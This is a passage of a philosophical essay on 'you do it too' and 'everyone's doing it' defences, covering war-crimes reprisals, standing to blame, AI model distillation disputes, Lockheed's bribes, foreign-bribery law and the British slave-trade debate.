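*The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic*, in an extract published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the judges' reasons. They thought the defence treated humanitarian law as a bargain in which each side is bound only while the other keeps its part. They held that states owe humanitarian duties to the international community as a whole, so one state's breach does not release another. The states that signed the Geneva Conventions of 1949 promised to respect them "in all circumstances". Some other treaties do work roughly like a bargain. If one country breaks a trade agreement by raising its tariffs, the other may be entitled to suspend the agreement. The general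 law of treaties often lets a state do this after a serious breach, but it makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties.

The moral reason for this is that soldiers cannot give up a civilian's protection on her behalf. A child asleep in Ahmići had made no agreement with the Croat forces and had broken none, so she would have kept her protection even if Muslim soldiers had committed every crime the defence alleged. The same reasoning supports Nuremberg's finding that Dönitz had wronged neutral crews, whatever the British were doing in the Skagerrak. It does not show that a British judge was a suitable person to punish him. That difficulty hardly arose in the Kupreškić case, because neither side was judging the other.

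A defendant might instead claim that an attack was a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. He would then have to show that the attack was a means of restoring the rule, whereas a defendant who pleads tu quoque needs to show only that the enemy did the same, even if his own act was pure revenge. This purpose also distinguishes a reprisal from breaking a rule to avoid losing out to competitors, as the aircraft maker Lockheed said it did when it paid bribes.

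Even where the law permits reprisals, the judges listed four limits:

1. They must be a last resort, after a warning has failed.
2. The highest political or military authorities must decide on them, not local commanders.
3. They must be proportionate to the enemy's violation and must end when it ends.
4. They must respect elementary considerations of humanity.

The judges added that reprisals against civilians are unlawful, partly because the victims may share nothing with the wrongdoers except their nationality and rulers. A 1977 protocol prohibits such reprisals in combat zones, and both Croatia and Bosnia had ratified it. The judges also held that customary law imposes the same ban on states that never ratified the protocol. They admitted that state practice gave this little consistent support, and relied heavily on the demands of humanity and public conscience. This is the weakest part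 of the ruling as law, but the judges did not need it to reach their verdict, because the protocol already bound both states.

### Who may condemn

The philosopher G. A. Cohen examines the question of standing in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which begins with a remark that Israel's ambassador to Britain, Zvi Shtauber, made on the BBC in 2003. Shtauber said that the Palestinians surely had some legitimate grievances but that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asks whether Israel's representatives were in a position to condemn terrorism, which he does not set out to defend.

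Cohen describes two ways of silencing a critic without denying that the act was wrong. One is to say "you do it too", which is the tu quoque, and the other is to say "you are involved in it yourself". A critic may be involved because he ordered the act, supplied the means for it, or left the other person with no acceptable alternative. An arms dealer who has never shot anyone can hardly denounce a customer for a murder he knew the customer was planning. Bertram (2003), in *Terror and civil liberties*, summarised an earlier lecture in which Cohen argued that people who leave terrorists with only morally unacceptable means disqualify themselves from complaining when the terrorists use them.

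Each answer works only against a critic to whom it applies, just as the shopkeeper's retort works only against the owner opposite. The charge of involvement also requires evidence. Someone who says "you left me no alternative" must show that there was none and, like George, has an interest in overlooking other options.

A later article with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, applies the argument to Cohen himself, contending that he had no standing to condemn Israel because his condemnation was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Anger alone seems a poor reason to disqualify a critic, since victims are usually angry and have the best claim of anyone to complain. The charge of groundlessness is more serious if true, but it is an objection to what Cohen said, not to his right to say it.

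In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace gave an influential explanation of why a hypocrite should lose the right, or standing, to blame others. Wallace argues that everyone has an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant. A hypocrite who has done the same wrong as his target protects his own interest but not the target's. He treats himself as more important, although the morality he appeals to rests on the idea that people count equally. Wallace also thinks that blaming others commits a person to examining his own conduct. A hypocrite can therefore recover his standing by admitting his fault and being prepared to accept criticism for it.

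On this account the Nuremberg judges did fairly well. They put the British order and Nimitz's statement in the judgment and did not add to Dönitz's sentence for acts their own side had also committed. They would have done better if any Allied admiral had been made to answer for those acts.

In *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013), Macalester Bell rejects the idea that people can lose their standing to blame. She agrees that hypocrisy is a fault, but argues that a hypocrite who blames someone can still draw attention to a wrong and defend the value that the wrongdoer ignored. We would want a man who once poisoned a well to speak up if he were the only person who saw his neighbour poisoning one.

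Bell seems right about the well, but much of what matters in that case is information, and Wallace can agree that a hypocrite should report a danger. The two accounts differ more when the critic demands an apology or expects sympathy as a victim. In those cases it seems fair to ask him to deal with his own record first.

### Training on a rival's outputs

AI companies have recently faced the tu quoque over distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accused the Chinese firm DeepSeek of doing this to its models in early 2025. A more detailed complaint from the American company Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.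 It says this violated Anthropic's terms of service and regional access restrictions. The three firms had not responded publicly when Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* appeared that month. On 30 September, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Many commentators answered that the American companies had taken other people's work first. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* pointed out that the same firms face widespread accusations of training on others' data without permission. Futurism's *Pointing Fingers* accused Google of hypocrisy for complaining of distillation after years of scraping the internet without paying copyright holders. Collins (2026), in *It's hard to feel sorry for AI companies*, thought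 China was giving the American companies "a taste of their own medicine".

This answer weakens some parts of the complaint more than others. In a letter to a US congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities American laboratories had developed. A novelist whose books went into a training set without her permission could accuse OpenAI of the same thing. If the company thinks training on her books is acceptable, it needs to explain why training on its own outputs is different. Without a good explanation, it is claiming a protection that it denies to others, which is what Wallace objects to.

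Anthropic can point to a difference, because it alleges that its rivals lied to get access, while a company that copied public web pages did not necessarily deceive anyone. So the comparison weakens the charge about fraudulent accounts less than the charge of free-riding. The novelist may reply that she never agreed to any terms, and that taking her work without asking was hardly more respectful. That is a reason to take her complaint seriously as well, but it doesn't make the accounts any less fraudulent.

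China's government has replied differently. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported on 9 September that a commerce ministry spokesperson had called the American allegations groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. Like Kranzbühler's argument about the treaty, this is a claim that the conduct is permissible, and it is partly right. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and says that laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But it objects to a competitor distilling Claude through false accounts, and the general legitimacy of the technique doesn't answer that charge.

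Beijing has also made the accusation in reverse. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported the claim in July. If the claim is true, this parallel is much closer than the one with books, but it would count only against the American companies that had trained on those examples.

Cohen's charge of involvement has less force here. A Chinese developer might say that Anthropic had barred it from using Claude openly and so left it no other way to use the model. That may be true, but the developer could have trained a model without Claude. By Anthropic's account this would have cost much more and taken longer, which makes the alternative unattractive but not unacceptable.

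The hypocrisy charge doesn't settle whether the accounts were fraudulent or whether governments should do anything about them. It also doesn't help the people whose work went into the models. If Claude learned from a novelist's books without her permission, and a Chinese model then learned from Claude, she can complain about both developers, and neither can defend itself by pointing to the other.

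## Lockheed's bribes and competitors who break the rules

In the early 1970s the American aircraft maker Lockheed secretly paid senior Japanese officials to help it sell its TriStar passenger jet to All Nippon Airways. A US Senate subcommittee exposed the payments in 1976. In 1983 a Tokyo court convicted Kakuei Tanaka, prime minister when the airline chose the TriStar, of accepting 500 million yen in bribes.

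Carl Kotchian, Lockheed's president, had authorised the payments, and Kavka summarises how he later defended them. Kotchian noted that US law did not forbid such payments at the time. He wrote that "we had to follow the functioning system" if the plane was to have a chance, and that this meant paying large sums on top of the sales commissions in the contract. He indicated that his competitors accepted the system too, and implied that they would have bribed the same officials if Lockheed had refused. Lockheed had already suffered several setbacks abroad, and its workers and shareholders badly needed the sale.

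Part of this is the replacement argument, since Kotchian suggests that the officials would have taken somebody's bribe anyway. On its own, that shows at best that paying was no worse than refusing. His argument about what Lockheed stood to lose is stronger. A rival aircraft maker that paid bribes could take Lockheed's customer, whereas American submarines in the Pacific did not put Dönitz at a disadvantage.

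### Morality as mutual restraint

Kavka's idea of a defensive violation explains why such a loss might matter morally. He follows Hobbes in treating much of morality as a set of restraints that benefit everyone. A rule against theft stops a merchant from stealing, but it also stops others from stealing from her, and she normally gains more than she gives up. She might gain even more by free-riding, which here means stealing while everyone else obeys the rule. Societies limit free-riding by punishing offenders and teaching people to play fair, but they never stop it completely. People who obey the rules therefore end up worse off than those who get away with breaking them.

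An offensive violation aims to gain an advantage over people who follow the rule, and Kavka thinks it is unfair and deserves punishment. A defensive violation aims only to avoid the disadvantage of obeying when others don't. Hobbes held that nobody has a duty to "make himself a prey to others". The two kinds of violation can look identical from outside, since a company that pays the first bribe in a market might hand the same official the same sum as one that matches three rivals' bribes.

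Kavka's main example is a manufacturer who has agreed to sell widgets to an honest foreign government. His life's work and the jobs of many loyal employees depend on the sale. A corrupt group then takes power and demands bribes. Widget companies from other countries regularly pay such bribes and would gladly take over the contract, and he can't stop them. He doesn't believe that refusing would reduce corruption, and his own country has no law against bribing foreign officials. Kavka concludes that the manufacturer may pay.

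Kavka takes another example from an article on Italian corporate tax by Arthur Kelly, the president of an American steel company. Italian companies understated their profits by 30 to 70 percent, and tax officials treated the declared figure as an opening bid. The manager of an American bank's Italian subsidiary refused to understate its profits. The authorities assumed he had, like everyone else, so the bank paid more than its fair share. Kavka thinks we may admire this manager, but that morality did not require him to be honest.

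The widget case is persuasive partly because Kavka stipulates facts a real manufacturer would have to find out. In the Lockheed case, the evidence that rivals would have paid bribes is Kotchian's word, and he had a strong motive to believe they would.

### When a company may break the rule

Kavka allows a defensive violation only under four restrictions. He takes the first two from Hobbes.

1. No authority effectively enforces the rule.
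2. The company is vulnerable to competitors who break it.
3. The vital interests of its owners or employees depend on its survival and profits.
4. Those interests outweigh the harm to innocent people and the unfairness to honest competitors.

Enforcement matters because if the courts reliably punish bribery, honest companies have little to fear from rivals who bribe, and can sue them. Kavka adds that the law's actual deterrent effect is what counts, because a company can suffer badly from crimes that nobody punishes. He says that in the Lockheed case the government condoned or encouraged the conduct. Tanaka's conviction makes this look too simple. The officials who took the money condoned it, but Japan also had prosecutors and judges who did not. It is harder to say whether they would have acted in 1972, with the prime minister involved.

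Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, suggests that a law-abiding company can instead lobby for stricter enforcement, persuade customers to boycott the offender, or cut costs elsewhere. He accepts that sometimes all of these fail, and that obeying the law can then put the company out of business. But he warns that businesspeople may be tempted to deceive themselves about whether they have reached that point.

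A company that dominates its industry can't plausibly say that it must bribe to survive. Lockheed could more plausibly claim to be vulnerable than most companies, since Congress had guaranteed $250 million of loans in 1971 to keep it out of bankruptcy. But even a company under real pressure can misjudge which course is more dangerous. In *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, Silver and Garofalo quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, who testified to the Irish parliament about the bank's lending before the 2008 crash. He said that if the bank had stopped lending, competitors would have gleefully met its customers' requests within a week, but that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did.

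Kavka thinks a corporation's right to defend itself comes from the people whose lives would be seriously damaged if it failed, rather than from any significant right to survive for its own sake. He presumes that most companies have such people, but this is doubtful for a large public company whose shareholders own many other stocks and whose engineers can find other jobs.

Silver and Garofalo reach a different conclusion from a similar starting point in Hobbes. They think competition may excuse wrongdoing, but they don't treat it as a justification. Most individuals inside a company can't use the excuse, because obeying the rule doesn't threaten their own vital interests. The company itself might be able to, but only if it counts as a person with vital interests. They doubt that many people who offer the excuse would accept that companies are such persons. A reader who rejects that idea can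 still sympathise with an employee who would lose her home, but not with Lockheed itself.

### Innocent people and honest competitors

In Kavka's original widget case, the main losers are the competitors who also offered bribes, and he thinks they have no complaint. He then changes the case so that refusing to pay might trigger an investigation and remove corrupt economic officials from office. Now the bribe harms the country's citizens, and Kavka finds it highly debatable whether the manufacturer may pay. He similarly changes his example of two gunmen in a lift by filling the lift with children who could die in a shootout.

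When the public learned of Lockheed's bribes, some high Japanese officials lost their positions. Kavka suggests that Lockheed might have achieved something similar much earlier if it had refused to pay and disclosed the demand. This possibility raises doubts about Kotchian's defence.

Kavka doesn't discuss another difficulty. If a company's rights come from the people who depend on it, then harm to the company should be counted as harm to those people. The machinists at a rival aircraft maker bribed nobody, and they needed the Japanese order as much as Lockheed's machinists did. Their employer's guilt may mean that it can't complain, but it isn't obvious why the machinists can't. Lockheed's jobs count in favour of the bribe only to the extent that they outnumber or matter more than the jobs lost elsewhere.

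Honest competitors have a stronger complaint about Lockheed's bribes than dishonest ones do. Suppose that one aircraft maker pays bribes, Lockheed starts paying them to keep up, and a third company still refuses. Lockheed's bribes defend it against the first company, but they also take business from the third, which still bears the cost of following the rule. Lockheed is a free-rider in relation to that third company. Kavka finds it ironic that people who break a rule to avoid being victims of free-riding become free-riders themselves.

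Each company that breaks the rule can put the remaining honest companies at a greater disadvantage, which gives more of them a reason to break it too, until the rule benefits nobody. Kavka concludes that leading companies have a special responsibility to obey, because others are more likely to imitate them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a leader's choice could matter. Suppose ten companies sell aircraft, and each of the nine smaller ones will start bribing if it sees either four rivals or the market leader doing so. If two small companies pay bribes, no others follow, but if the leader pays them, all ten soon do. The leader could then truthfully say that everyone was doing it, even though the others had followed its example. The same could happen when AI companies make their safety commitments depend on what competitors do.

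Kavka admits he has no general way of weighing the violator's interests against everyone else's, and leaves this to a fuller moral theory. He thinks his restrictions are still useful when each applies only partly. He imagines a company that considers running misleading advertisements for a dangerous product because an unscrupulous rival already does. The company is somewhat vulnerable, its staff might cope if it closed, and a lawsuit might work. The advertisements would hurt consumers and an honest competitor. Kavka thinks these facts together make the advertisements wrong, though none is decisive alone, and he suspects many real cases are similar.

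### Ronald Green's conditions for "everyone's doing it"

The ethicist Ronald Green asked more generally when it is acceptable to join in conduct that is common but undesirable. His article *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* proposes five conditions. The first is that refusing would unavoidably harm the person or company that refuses. Green would count harm as unavoidable even if there were a way out, such as when a company could escape a hardship only by going out of business.

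Green also uses a consideration that the philosopher Marcus Singer had used to rule out violence when nobody's life is in danger. It presumably requires some proportion between the harm a person avoids and the harm he does. A manager would not be allowed to physically attack someone over a lost contract, however common such attacks were.

Under the third and fourth conditions, Green asks what public rule the conduct implies, and whether that rule would encourage others to behave badly or discourage them. This applies even to secret conduct, because he asks what would follow if it were known. He thinks Williams missed this in the case of Jim and the captives. If Jim shoots one captive to save nineteen, he encourages other killers to use bystanders in the same way. Similarly, a company that pays a bribe shows officials that demanding one works.

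The fifth condition is a version of the worse-actor argument. It is met when refusing would unavoidably bring equal or greater harm on the people affected. Green thinks of it as the *Judenrat* condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe. Members of these councils often argued that if they did not cooperate, the Germans would take direct control and make Jews suffer even more. Green considers this argument logically valid but says it usually turned out to be factually wrong. So even people who knew the danger firsthand, and had far better motives than Kotchian, could be wrong about what would happen if they refused.

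Richard De George replied in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). He observed that children try this argument on their parents without success, and that businesspeople try it when they say that everyone in a country pays bribes. He wrote that Abraham knew better than to use it on God. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men could be found there, and did not claim that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

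De George is right that a practice isn't justified just because many companies follow it, but Green's conditions don't depend only on how many do. A practice could be universal and still fail them because a company could refuse without much harm to itself. In his answer, *Everyone's Doing It*, Green (1991) calls his reading of Kant's categorical imperative "literally a 'legislative' metaphor". On this reading, a manager who wants to join in should imagine passing a law that lets everyone in the same position do so. This test is more demanding than checking what competitors do, and Kotchian would have trouble passing it, because a law allowing every struggling exporter to bribe would be very attractive to corrupt officials.

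### Rules that bind whatever rivals do

Hughes thinks many theories of why people should obey the law don't settle what a company should do when its rivals break it. If the duty to obey comes from fairness, the company must either be unfair to honest competitors by breaking the law or suffer unfairness by obeying, and it is unclear how to compare the two. Kavka's last restriction has the same problem.

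Hughes tries to avoid the comparison for laws that directly decide who may use money, land and other physical resources. Every business relies on such laws to protect its stock and its bank account. Suppose a shopkeeper hides cash sales from the tax office because the shop opposite does. Hughes regards tax evasion as theft from the public, so the shopkeeper's customers are victims of unfairness too. If they shoplift to even things up, they are acting on his principle, and he has no standing to complain. Since he can't accept everyone acting on that principle, Hughes concludes that the shopkeeper may not act on it either, even if his shop fails.

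For the same reason, Hughes thinks a company may not underpay staff for overtime even if its competitors do. But he makes exceptions. People may break tax law if their lives depend on untaxed work because no other work is available. A company may also break some useful but less essential rules to keep up with rivals. If one removal firm ignores one-hour parking limits and so can offer cheaper moves, Hughes thinks other firms may do the same to protect their position.

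He agrees with Kavka about the Italian taxes, but for a different reason. He thinks negotiating had become a custom that replaced the written law. A practice can become such a custom only if the community at large accepts it, not just the companies that benefit. Kotchian's "functioning system" does not seem to meet this standard. Lockheed kept its payments secret, and their disclosure caused a national scandal in Japan.

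Hughes doesn't discuss foreign bribery, and laws against it don't fit neatly into his main category. But he extends his argument to other rules that business needs, such as contract law. A company that wants courts to uphold its contracts needs officials who don't sell their decisions. That seems a good reason to treat bribery laws more like contract law than like parking rules.

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath starts from the fact that competition allows people to treat each other in ways that would be antisocial elsewhere. A seller who cuts prices hurts other sellers, but society has reason to encourage this because buyers benefit. Heath compares this to athletics. When one runner trains harder, the others must do the same to keep up, and they may all finish in the same order as before. The extra effort still produces a better spectacle and usually improves their health. When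 one runner takes steroids, the others face the same pressure to keep up, but the drugs seriously damage their health, so sporting authorities ban them and test for them.

On this comparison, bribery is much more like taking steroids than like training. It forces rivals to spend money without making anyone's aircraft better, and the airline may end up with the worse plane. Bribery is still not healthy competition when every manufacturer pays, and stopping all of them becomes more urgent because a company that refuses on its own may only lose the sale.

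Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, rejects Heath's view that markets have a distinct morality and argues that ordinary morality can accommodate competition. On either view, Lockheed could be allowed to undercut a rival's price, but its bribes would not be acceptable merely because they were a way of competing.

A clean runner may still wonder what to do until testing improves. According to Silver and Garofalo, Green thinks agents in a position like this are justified, while Heath, in his later work, considers them excused. One of Heath's examples is the American pulp and paper industry around 2009, when a regulatory loophole rewarded companies for burning more fossil fuel. Companies did so to avoid bankruptcy, although it clearly harmed the environment. If Heath is right, their managers deserve less blame, but the people who breathed the smoke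 still had grounds for complaint.

### Does competition make sellers less ethical?

Economists have studied whether competition leads companies to behave worse. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) model the replacement argument, which they call "replacement logic". They assume that suppliers care about the consequences of what they sell and that many buyers prefer less ethical suppliers. A corrupt official wants a bribe, for example, and an addict wants a doctor who prescribes freely. They find that even fierce competition need not drive out ethical behaviour under these conditions.

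Suppose a snack company can print an honest label or one that hides how much sugar is in the packet. Buyers will pay 10 cents less for a packet with the honest label, and the owner would give up 12 cents a packet to be honest. If he prints the honest label and cuts the price by 10 cents, he sells as many packets as before and gives up less on each than he was willing to. This is true whether he has one rival or fifty. If he would give up only 8 cents, he will mislead his customers however many rivals he has.

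A simplified version of the model makes the reason clearer. Let *P* be the price and *a* the level of ethical behaviour. Let *φ*(*a*) be what that behaviour costs the buyer, in money. The number of units sold depends on the net price, *N* = *P* + *φ*(*a*). If each unit costs *c*(*a*) to make, and the supplier gives a weight *α* to its moral effect *W*(*a*), each sale is worth

*N* − *φ*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + *αW*(*a*)

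to the supplier. For any given net price, the supplier therefore chooses the *a* that makes the last three terms as large as possible. Nothing about the number or behaviour of competitors appears in those terms.

The result changes if the supplier can't adjust the price. Suppose a regulator fixes the price of a packet so that the owner earns 50 cents on each, and he sells 1,000 packets with the misleading label, which is worth $500 to him. An honestly labeled packet is worth 62 cents to him, because he values honesty at 12 cents a packet. With weak competition, the honest label might lose him 100 customers. He would still prefer it, because the remaining 900 packets would be worth $558. With strong competition, he might lose 400 customers, and the remaining 600 packets would be worth only $372, so he would use the misleading label.

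Competition can also cut profits so far that an ethical supplier can't afford to lower its price. If the snack company earned only 8 cents a packet, a 10-cent cut would mean selling at a loss, and the owner would have to copy his rivals or close. This is close to the situation in which Kavka allows defensive violations. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest protecting highly ethical suppliers and non-profits from intense competition in such cases, rather than weakening competition policy in general.

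Their result does not show that companies behave well, since owners who care little about honesty will be dishonest in any market. It also holds only if a lower price can make up for whatever the buyer loses. This is more plausible for snacks than for aircraft, because a discount on a TriStar would have helped the airline but might not have mattered to an official who wanted money for himself.

Evidence from laboratory experiments is less clear. In a 2013 study, Armin Falk and Nora Szech let subjects take money in return for having a mouse killed. About 46 percent of those deciding alone accepted 10 euros or less, compared with about 72 percent of those who traded in pairs. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main difference but noticed that the traders had made repeated decisions, while the people deciding alone had made only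 one. Further treatments showed that the difference was caused by repetition, not trading.

This warning also applies to experiments on replacement, because a market and a private choice usually differ in more than the presence of a competitor. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir have also become more cautious about their finding that people avoid the replacement excuse when a social norm condemns the act. They called this a "clear pattern" in 2017, but in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023) they claimed only that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse's influence. The finding therefore gives tentative support to the idea that bribery laws, besides threatening punishment, might make "someone else will" a less tempting excuse by stating clearly that bribery is wrong.

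### Foreign-bribery law and the American pause

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977, after investigators found that Lockheed was one of hundreds of American companies that had made questionable payments abroad. The Act makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business, so later executives could not repeat Kotchian's point about US law. They could still say that foreign rivals were free to bribe, and some European governments let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. In 1997, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, signed a convention that requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime.

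Kavka's argument supports this approach. If rules bind all the main exporters and governments enforce them, fewer companies can claim that they must bribe in self-defence. But governments that sign the convention may not enforce it, and it does little to help a company that loses a contract to an unpunished briber.

In February 2025 President Trump paused most FCPA enforcement for 180 days. According to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), his order called for new guidelines that would prioritise "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations". This reasoning resembles Kotchian's defence, but it covers all of a country's companies. Some of them may have been losing vital business to foreign bribers, but others were large and profitable, and Kavka would not let them use the argument. The pause also risked making other countries less willing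 to enforce their own laws, since the United States had long taken the lead. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argued that the pause, together with staff cuts and sanctions reversals, had weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption.

The Justice Department effectively ended the pause on 9 June 2025, when it issued the guidelines. They direct prosecutors to focus on drug cartels, national security and serious misconduct. *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (Safwat, 2026) notes that they also prioritize harm to identifiable US competitors. That priority gives some help to the honest companies Kavka worried about, provided they are American. The priorities do not include harm to ordinary citizens of the country where officials take the bribes, although a bribe may hurt them most.

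The FCPA remains in force, but the government enforces it more selectively. In *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, McBride (2026) found only one corporate action dated that year on the Justice Department's enforcement page, which hechecked in October and the department had last updated in July. The company, Scoular, had bribed Mexican officials with more than $400,000 through customs brokers, and agreed to pay over $10 million in penalties. Mondaq's summer *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reported that the department was trying to drop some prominent older prosecutions, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases, had started none that year.

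Individuals still face prosecution. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 October Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America. BizJet had settled in 2012.

On 16 November the department announced its first case under a newer law, the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which lets it prosecute foreign officials who demand bribes. The widget manufacturer's trouble began with such a demand, and punishing the official relieves the pressure on every company he might approach, including honest ones. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases may also lead prosecutors to look more closely at the companies that dealt with the official.

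## The British slave trade and the claim that other nations would take it over

Lockheed paid its bribes, so nobody could test Kotchian's prediction that its rivals would have paid if it hadn't. Defenders of the British slave trade similarly predicted that France, Portugal and the Netherlands would take over the trade if Britain gave it up. Their prediction can be checked, because Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807 and historians have estimated how many people other nations' ships took from Africa afterwards.

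In the 1790s Britain transported more enslaved people across the Atlantic than any other country. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, put its share at 52 percent between 1791 and 1805. A popular campaign against the trade had begun in the 1780s, and in 1791 and 1792 its supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the House of Commons, lost a vote on abolition in 1791 and tried again on 2 April 1792.

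### Who would take over

By then most speakers agreed that the trade should end eventually. A common objection to ending it at once was that this would do Africans little good, because French and Dutch merchants would buy the people British merchants no longer bought. Fifteen years later, Wilberforce still gave this replacement argument its own section in *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (1807).

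Some defenders added that foreign captains would treat their captives more cruelly, which turned the objection into a worse-actor argument. They could cite Sir William Dolben's 1788 law, which limited how many people a British ship could carry for its size. But the British trade was so deadly that a rival could not have been many times worse. In a 1789 speech, reprinted in AmblesideOnline's *Wilberforce and Pitt*, Wilberforce said that 12.5 percent of captives died at sea, another 4.5 percent between landing and sale, and another third during "seasoning", their first period in the islands. He put the total at about half.

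If half the captives on British ships died, then, counting deaths alone, *h* is 50 for every 100 captives, and *H* is at most 100, which would require everyone on the foreign ship to die. Trading was the less harmful course only if *pq* was above one half. With a foreign death rate of 60 percent, *pq* would have to be above five sixths. Dolben's law may have made British ships somewhat less deadly than Wilberforce's figures suggest, which would help the argument a little. The merchants deserve little credit for that, since according to Wilberforce they had warned that the trade could not continue with fewer than two captives per ton.

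Another version of the worse-actor argument was that African captors would kill anyone they could not sell. A witness named Frazer testified that a boy had been killed this way after a buyer refused him. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied that the boy had run away three times and that his owner had had to pay each time to get him back. One killing with its own explanation was poor evidence of what would happen to tens of thousands of people. Wilberforce and Pitt also argued that European demand led African rulers to raid villages for captives. If so, many of the people whom buyers claimed to be rescuing would have been at home with their families without that demand.

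### Pitt's reply

Pitt addressed the replacement argument near the end of a long speech in the debate of 2 April 1792, published in London that year as *The speech of the Right Honourable William Pitt*. He said that people seldom stated the argument distinctly, but he feared it had a very wide influence.

Pitt argued that if the trade was even a thousandth part as criminal as he believed, Britain should give it up whether or not other countries kept it. He also addressed the prediction that other nations would take over Britain's share, saying that people should be "extremely sure indeed" that an evil is incurable before they use this as a reason to go on contributing to it.

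Pitt thought other nations probably would not take over the British trade. France was unlikely to, because Saint-Domingue, the colony that had bought three quarters of the slaves in the French empire, was in the middle of an uprising. He asked where the Portuguese, the Dutch and the Spanish would find the money. To replace Britain they would have to buy 30,000 or 40,000 people at £40 or £50 each, which he said would take at least £1.5 million. (His lowest figures give £1.2 million.) If they raised the money by withdrawing from other kinds of commerce, British merchants could take over that business. This last point may have reassured the merchants, but Africans would be just as badly off on Portuguese ships.

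### Each nation points to the others

Pitt said that every slave-trading nation could use the same argument. His opponents called themselves friends of humanity who were only waiting for the French and the Dutch to stop. He imagined those nations answering, "Why should we abolish the slave-trade when Great Britain has not abolished?" He thought they would have a better case than his opponents did, because no country in Europe was more deeply involved in the trade than Britain, and its Parliament had collected volumes of evidence about it. If Parliament studied that evidence and still allowed the trade, foreigners could take its decision as a sign that the trade was just.

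Suppose that Britain, France and the Netherlands would each give up the trade if the other two did. Each can truthfully say that the others are still trading and give that as its reason to continue. If all three do so, the trade never ends. Pitt compared this to the Roman poet Horace's image of a man who waits for a river to run dry before he crosses.

The opponents of abolition needed to know whether France would continue the slave trade if Britain stopped, but they could only observe France trading while Britain was trading too. This was weak evidence for a high *p*, because each country's choice could depend partly on the other's.

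It doesn't follow that France would have stopped. A country may be determined to trade whatever its neighbours do, and its neighbours can correctly predict that it will. Pitt's point is stronger against the idea that such a prediction shifts the guilt to someone else. He said that if Britain carried on, it would have to answer for other nations' crimes as well as its own, because it would have given them their argument. This goes too far if it means that those nations would no longer be to blame. A Lisbon merchant who quoted Parliament would still be responsible for the people in his own ship, though Britain might be complicit.

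The Commons did not follow Pitt's advice. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed inserting the word "gradually" into Wilberforce's motion, and won by 195 votes to 125. The amended motion then passed by 230 to 85. According to a later Commons speech, reprinted in African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011), the House then set 1 January 1796 as the date for abolition. The House of Lords shelved the measure, and war with revolutionary France then made conservatives hostile to any reform. Wilberforce suspected that "gradually" was meant to postpone abolition indefinitely. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls Dundas a "Great Delayer" but acknowledges that historians are divided into two irreconcilable schools over him.

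British ships took about 30,000 people a year from Africa in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, according to SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database that historians have compiled from shipping records. At that rate, they would have taken about 450,000 people during the delay between the debate of 1792 and abolition in 1807.

### A bean from every plate

Each nation's trade also depended on thousands of people, including shipowners, insurers, planters and the households that bought sugar. Most of them could have correctly said that the trade would continue if they alone withdrew.

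The philosopher Jonathan Glover considered this kind of defence in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains his best-known example. A hundred villagers each have 100 beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody misses one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed no one. But together they have taken all 10,000 beans, and the villagers have no lunch. The result is the same as if each bandit had taken one villager's whole plate, in which case each would plainly have deprived someone of lunch.

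Glover answers with his Principle of Divisibility: when many small contributions add up to a harm, each counts as a fraction of that harm, even if it is too small to notice. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, so he is responsible for one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a merchant who owned a hundredth share in each of a hundred slave ships did as much harm as one who owned a single ship outright.

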